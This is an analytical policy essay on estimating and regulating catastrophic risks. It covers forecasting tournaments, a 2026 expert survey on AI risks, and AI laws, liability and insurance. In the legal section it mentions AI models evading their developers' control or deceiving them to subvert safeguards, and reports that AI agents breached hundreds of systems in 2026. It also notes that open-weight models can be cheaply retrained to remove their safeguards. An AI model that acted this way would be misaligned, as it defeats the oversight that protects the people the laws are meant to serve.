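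*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then debated again after the organisers merged the teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

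The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. The gap on extinction was wider:

| Extinction by 2100 from | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute also stresses. The 84-fold ratio for pathogens needs caution because only seven biological experts answered the final survey, and the organisers kept these questions out of the debates for fear that participants would spread dangerous ideas. Williams also notes that, despite the gap in their totals, the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. At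 least one group may not have made its total consistent with its estimates for these routes. The experts may also have had in mind a route that the questions missed.

Months of debate hardly changed anyone's views. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong for decades. They support this with the finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The format may also have contributed. One participant thought that comment threads were a poor place to change minds about anything so complicated, and wished for calls.

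The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives extinction risks unusual attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. The experts had usually thought about the subject before, but nobody has shown that wording doesn't affect their answers too.

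The organisers' review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute), covers the 38 short-range questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely. Both groups were too hopeful about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

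The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasts were no better than assuming no change or a continuation of the current trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. Most important for governments, short-run accuracy had no clear connection with a person's estimates of long-run risk. The AI results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters on how fast AI will advance, but a forecaster who predicts that speed correctly can still misjudge the danger. The scores therefore don't yet show which column of the table a ministry should rely on. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

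Small samples, at least, can be fixed. The tournament had 13 nuclear experts. For a 2024 study, the institute and a nuclear research group surveyed more nuclear experts than anyone had before, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024).

### The 2026 survey of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to compare dangers from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years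 to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. These were the five that scored worst for expected severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
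| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With safeguards, the first two fell to 12% and competitive races to 7%, but no risk fell below 5%.

These numbers look very different from the tournament's, mostly because the Delphi study defines "catastrophic" much more broadly. Its definition covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, rights or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Shulman and Thornley's is 5 billion. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of annual world output, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more. An expert could expect several such losses from cybercrime and still think a global catastrophe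 very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030 under the stricter definitions.

The choice of average also affects the estimates. The tournament reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The Delphi experts did disagree most about the extremes.

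The survey's participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Each person rated only the risks in their own field, where concern is likely to be highest, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. The researchers also left "pragmatic" safeguards undefined, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

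A government can't add up the 24 probabilities, because one event could count under several categories. It also can't use the survey to rank its spending, because the intervals for the five worst risks overlap heavily and the survey didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost. The survey is strongest as evidence that informed people expect serious harm from many uses of AI and think moderate safeguards would prevent much of it.

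### Why survival is weak evidence

Humanity's survival so far does not show that extinction is unlikely, because nobody could have observed the opposite. If a thousand inhabited planets each faced a 1% chance of extinction per century, about 950 would still have people after five centuries. If the chance were 50%, about 30 would. Historians on the surviving planets would find an unbroken record of survival in both cases, so they could not use that record to work out which risk they had faced. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

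One view is that humanity's survival so far carries no information about the risk of extinction, because anyone able to consult the record will find that humanity has survived. Another is that survival was still more probable if the risk was low, so it counts as ordinary evidence. The dispute hardly matters for dangers that began with nuclear weapons. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 45% if the annual risk of extinction is 1%, and about 99% if it is 0.01%. So even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

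The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave plenty of survivors. People would have been around to record most nuclear wars, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence about the risk of nuclear war, although the period is short. The dispute does matter for natural extinction risks, where the human record is far longer, but scientists can use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's survival, such as craters on the Moon.

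### When the calculation itself is wrong

Physicists used this kind of outside evidence when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the Earth's matter into strange matter. If colliders could make such particles, cosmic rays should make them too, and would by now have destroyed the Moon or many stars. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the safety limits that two groups derived from this evidence. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million.

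Even a limit this small, multiplied by 6 billion people, allows an expected loss of up to 120 deaths. It is a limit and not an estimate, as Kent stresses, and the true risk may be zero. Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think it was zero.

The physicists then misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit was 2 in 100 million for every ten years, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it was compatible with the near-certain destruction of the Earth in that time. Busza and colleagues, in the other group, first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and dropped the remark after Kent objected.

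Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew the general lesson in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if its reasoning is sound. The chance that a government needs also covers the case where it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

The physicists calculated a risk of 2 in 100 million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times the figure they calculated. Most of the total risk therefore comes from the possibility that they made a mistake, and refining the original calculation would not reduce it. The same chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 5%, so the problem is specific to very small numbers.

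Kent argued that consistency with radiation safety standards would require a risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year. No single argument could credibly establish a risk that low, since scientists make errors far more often. A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions, because both would have to fail. An official who receives a tiny probability should therefore ask who has tried to find fault with it, and whether those people had a stake in the answer.

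### Using estimates that differ tenfold

A ministry planning with such numbers can begin by publishing the range, along with the definition of the event and the method used. A single figure in the middle would hide the disagreement and suggest knowledge that nobody has. If the ministry needs one number for a calculation, it shouldn't pick the lower one just because it seems more sober. For example, if it thinks the experts (3%) and the superforecasters (0.38%) are equally likely to be right about extinction from AI, its own estimate is the average, about 1.7%, which is more than four times the lower figure and over half the higher one.

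Next, a ministry can check whether the disagreement changes the ranking. Both groups rate AI as the most likely of the three risks to cause extinction, so a ministry that only wants to know the largest extinction risk can stop there. The groups disagree about second place, which experts give to pathogens and superforecasters give to nuclear weapons. The ranking also depends on the outcome being considered. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%) but less likely to kill everyone.

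Because spending should follow marginal returns, the ministry also has to run this test on actions. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, measure the return as the cut in the probability of catastrophe per unit of cost, which works as long as the catastrophes are about equally severe. Consider two hypothetical programmes of equal cost, one that would cut the extinction risk from nuclear weapons by 5% and one that would do the same for pathogens. In percentage points, they would achieve:

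| | Nuclear programme | Pathogen programme |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' figures | 0.0275 | 0.0505 |
| Superforecasters' figures | 0.0037 | 0.0006 |

The choice depends on whom the ministry believes. But if the pathogen programme cut its risk by 50% instead of 5%, it would be the better choice on either set of figures (0.505 against 0.0275, and 0.006 against 0.0037), and the ministry could choose it without deciding whose figures are right.

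When the choice of policy changes with the probability estimate, a study may be worth paying for if it could change the decision and costs less than a better decision is worth. Research on nuclear winter is a good candidate because much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction depends on it. For pathogens, Williams suggests asking forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies and to answer short-run questions, such as how many companies that make DNA to order will screen their customers. The short-run forecasts can be checked within a few years, soon enough for a ministry to learn whose judgement to trust and move its money accordingly.

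## Rules: licences, thresholds and bans

A government that trusts a forecast enough to act on it can spend money or make rules. How well a rule works against a catastrophic risk depends on whom it binds, what triggers it, what people must show before they go ahead, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A weakness in any one of these can leave the risk largely unchanged.

### Bans, approvals and duties to disclose

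The simplest rule is an outright ban. US law makes it a crime to produce or possess the smallpox virus without the health department's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. Nobody has to assess a risk beforehand, and a court can easily decide whether someone broke the rule. Bans suit activities with almost no legitimate use. They are much harder to apply to research or software that is mostly beneficial, because legislators must either give up the benefits or define the dangerous part precisely.

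Under prior approval, a company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe enough before using or selling it. Governments require this for nuclear reactors, airliners and new medicines. Under a duty to disclose and manage risk, the company may go ahead without permission, but it must examine the danger, take precautions and tell the public or an authority what it has done. The authority usually steps in only after something has gone wrong.

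Approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones. Disclosure lets a dangerous product through if the company misjudges it, and no fine can undo a catastrophe. Suppose that waiting for approval costs $2 billion in lost benefits, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that the regulator would detect half of all catastrophically dangerous products. Approval is then worth the delay if the chance that the product is that dangerous is above:

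$2 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500

If the regulator detects only one dangerous product in 100, the break-even chance rises to 2%. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell dangerous products from safe ones.

### A numerical target for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the country. In a policy statement of 1986, it set goals for how safe they should be. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is:

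0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million per year

A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles.

This risk is too small to observe directly, so the commission's staff use intermediate targets. The annual chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000, and the annual chance of a large early release of radioactive material below 1 in 100,000. Analysts estimate these chances with causal chains like the one for nuclear war, but they have far better data, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

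The commission uses the goals to judge whether its detailed rules, such as those on backup power, are strict enough. The goals do not bind plant owners directly. The commission also keeps inspectors at the plants and can fine an owner or order a reactor to shut down.

A target for each reactor doesn't limit the total risk. If all 94 or so American reactors were exactly at the core-damage target, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 0.9% a year and 31% over 40 years. Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami in 2011 knocked out the power to their cooling systems. An analyst who treated failures at those reactors as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of losing all three.

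The American goals count deaths, so they largely leave out the harm from an accident that empties a region without killing its residents. At Fukushima, radiation caused no prompt deaths, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

A regulator could write a similar target for AI, but companies would have no accepted way to show that they met it. They have no equivalent of the failure records for pumps and valves, and the two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave estimates of the chance of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of eight.

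### Gene synthesis and the supplier outside the rule

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new framework. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed legally requiring the suppliers themselves to screen.

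That would be a large change, because the 2024 framework placed requirements only on buyers spending federal money. A terrorist with private funds did not have to use a supplier that screened orders, and a supplier willing to lose federally funded customers could skip screening.

Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, the chance of stopping the order is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If the buyer seeks out a supplier that doesn't screen, the chance is zero. Raising coverage to 99% would increase the first figure to 94% but leave the second at zero. Partial coverage still stops careless buyers and makes others search harder, but the people most likely to search are those with the most serious plans. Some suppliers are abroad, so no country can close the gap without international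 agreements.

Suppliers that do screen also make mistakes. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. A legal duty to screen would need regular tests of this kind, because a supplier can formally comply while using software that misses simple disguises.

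### AI laws in December 2026

The main AI laws on catastrophic risk apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, measured in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

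These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It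 may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

Newsom has since signed two bills on outside checks, CIO Dive reported. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) said an earlier version of the bill would set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state law.

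New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act, described in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The table also includes two voluntary federal arrangements.

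| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
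| California SB 813 (January 2027) | A developer's decision to seek verification | None for developers; verifiers must meet state requirements | Verifiers, under the Government Operations Agency | None for staying out |
| California AB 1405 | Auditing AI under a state law | Auditors enrol and meet minimum standards | Government Operations Agency | None for developers |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a statement of ownership | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
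| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, most duties on large developers from 2028) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit | Independent auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal early access (June 2026) | A developer's decision to take part | Let the government examine a model before release | Federal government | None |
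| White House Accord (September 2026) | A company's signature | Internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's auditors and board | None |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because it would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

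The American state laws rely instead on a standard that each company writes. A developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its own framework, so a detailed promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication lets outsiders criticise the framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk also violate the law. But a company can still comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

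The fines are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million and the Californian maximum $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue. New York's legislature cut its planned fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that would save more than a few million dollars by breaking the law once has little financial reason to obey it, apart from the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a new company that trains a huge model before it has $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

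The Illinois audit is an improvement because someone outside the company must review unredacted documents, and the company must publish the findings in redacted form. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and AI researchers rarely have audit experience.

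### The federal position

Congress has not passed a law that overrides these state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

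The most prominent bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The sponsors' earlier draft proposed limiting state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

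In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's approach would keep the Illinois audit if the federal one were weaker. But somebody would have to decide which rule is stricter when, for example, a state demands faster reports with less information.

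PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the National Governors Association also wants to divide responsibility. Washington would oversee risks of national and international scope, and states would govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate. Federal oversight makes sense for catastrophic risks, because most of the people an Illinois audit protects live outside Illinois. But if Congress removes the state laws before it has a working substitute, nobody in the United States will have a legal duty to manage those risks.

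In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable AI models before their release. Companies can decline to take part, so the process isn't a licence. TechTarget attributes the order mainly to concerns about cybersecurity, misuse and national security. Early access could give officials time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It has no legal force, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, although Trump called it "morally binding". No federal agency supervises it. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results, but did not specify what the auditor must test.

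On 3 December, the White House announced the Accord's first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. If they hire the auditors on time, they will have them a year before Illinois requires them. The Illinois law will still add a public report and a penalty, and will cover large developers that never signed the Accord.

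### What "catastrophic" means in these laws

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack or a serious crime; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition as the final text.

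Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is 100 million times as high, and even the Delphi survey's broad definition set the threshold at a million. For systemic risk, the EU AI Act refers to effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths.

A low threshold is sensible for a law meant to prevent disasters. A developer that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will also find some of the ways it could kill millions, since a model that helps with one biological weapon may help with a worse one. Smaller incidents should also be much more common. There are eight tenfold steps between 50 deaths and 5 billion. If each step cut the frequency of incidents to a third, there would be about 6,600 incidents above 50 deaths for each one above 5 billion. The true ratio is unknown, but regulators have to learn from smaller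 incidents because the lessons of a global catastrophe would come too late.

However, the definition is a poor guide to priorities because it puts a risk of 60 deaths in the same category as a risk of 6 billion, as the top column of the British risk matrix does. The maximum fine for neglecting either risk is also the same.

The state laws also leave out some of the worst outcomes, such as a slow handover of decisions to AI. Concentration of power, which worried the Delphi experts, isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. The laws exempt lawful activity by the federal government, which could exclude many military uses. Losses from thousands of separate frauds may also never count, even if they add up to far more than $1 billion.

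SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Developers would not have to report a breach in California if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage, unless it met the deception clause. Yet governments would most want to study near misses like these. Legislators could fix this by requiring reports of any serious loss of control, even if it did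 no harm.

### The case against rules

The industry's main objection is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, so it shows little about the cost of three laws that apply only to developers of the largest models.

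The association's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The worry is reasonable for some laws, such as those on age verification, but the three frontier laws mostly exempt small businesses. Their thresholds are identical and their duties overlap, so Latham & Watkins expect that, apart from the audit, developers will need only modest changes to adapt to the Illinois law. Costs could rise considerably if more states join in with different definitions.

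A better objection is that rules go out of date. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters that a model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

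DeepSeek trained a model with a thirtieth of the computing power set by the American threshold and a third of that set by the European one, yet reported results close to those of the best closed models of the time. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more models with dangerous abilities.

California's technology department must recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but this helps only if legislators act on the advice. The European Commission has a quicker option, because it can designate a model below the threshold itself. Letting companies write their own frameworks also avoids fixing today's technical methods in law, but it allows the weak standards described earlier. The risk that rules become outdated is also an argument against a federal freeze on state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that "three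 years is a lifetime in AI".

Critics also warn that developers will move abroad. Moving would not exempt them from these laws, which apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To avoid the laws, a company would have to give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois. Withholding a product is more plausible than moving, and Meta has kept some of its models out of the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty.

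The harder problem, similar to the one with DNA suppliers, is that anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study that the Harvard Gazette covered, says this costs at most a few thousand dollars and that open models lag the best closed ones by about six months. Someone who does this uses fewer than 10^26 operations, so they aren't a frontier developer under SB 53. Rules on the leading companies may therefore give us months to prepare defences, but they can't keep a capability out of reach permanently.

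There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply. California legislators recorded in SB 53 that the main developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. Most leading developers, though not Meta, signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for meeting the AI Act's duties. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity makes standards that companies write themselves hard to enforce, although without the law the Midas Project would have had no violation to allege.

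California's emergency office will publish its first summary of critical incidents from January 2027, but only with anonymous, combined figures. The breaches of 2026 happened while SB 53 was in force, so the law didn't prevent them. Nobody knows whether it made such breaches rarer, because there are no comparable records from before the law.

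## Liability, insurance and state guarantees

The fines in the new AI laws are small compared with the harm that legislators want to prevent. A lawsuit can cost a company far more, because a company found liable must pay for the damage it caused. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes should keep spending on safety until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Officials don't need to know which precautions work, because the company works that out itself.

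Courts mainly apply either strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm, or negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell explained why this fails for very large accidents. As Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out, a company can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger liability as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose an AI developer with $50 billion in assets runs a project that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm:

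Expected harm: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Expected liability: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The company would turn down a $100 million precaution that removed the whole risk, even though it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. It would also go ahead with a project that earned it $1 billion but caused that $5 billion in expected harm. If the catastrophe left nobody to bring a claim, the company's expected liability would be zero however rich it was.

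In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the harm. A company that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead.

Negligence works somewhat better. Suppose the law requires precautions that would halve the risk. Under strict liability, they would cut the developer's expected liability from $50 million to $25 million, so it would spend at most $25 million on them. Under negligence, taking them would remove the liability altogether, so it would spend up to $50 million. But a court must be able to decide what proper care was, which is hard for a new technology. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that US law has two main gaps. Victims must prove negligence,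 and courts can rarely award large punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

The company also has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, a policy for the whole $5 trillion would cost $5 billion, and 99% of that would cover losses the company could not have paid itself.

Researchers have proposed four main repairs, which differ in who prices the risk:

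| Repair | Who prices the risk | From what data |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Private insurers | Past claims if there are any, otherwise inspections and models of how accidents happen |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Judges and juries | Evidence about one incident and the larger disasters it points to |
| Industry pool, as in nuclear power | Insurers for the first layer; the law sets the shares of the second | Inspections for the first layer; the actual cost of an accident for the second |
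| State as insurer of last resort | A public agency | Surveys of experts, including the developers |

### Compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes strict liability for developers of the most capable AI models when their systems cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance and would owe damages only up to a legal cap. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. In the example, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover would be $200 million, which is four times what the company would otherwise expect to pay but only 4% of the expected harm.

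Insurance also helps with overconfidence. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead, and a premium makes it pay upfront, based on someone else's estimate of the risk. According to a summary on AI Frontiers, Weil has argued for compulsory insurance over auditors chosen by developers, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

Insurance can also make a company more careless. Shavell found that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium. If they can't, the insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a $1 billion policy on a nuclear plant. It might skimp on staff training that the insurer can't check, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million to lose.

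AI insurers struggle to observe how much care their customers take. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. A handful of frontier developers should be easier to inspect than thousands of ordinary businesses, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated tests leave insurers unable to evaluate the most capable models.

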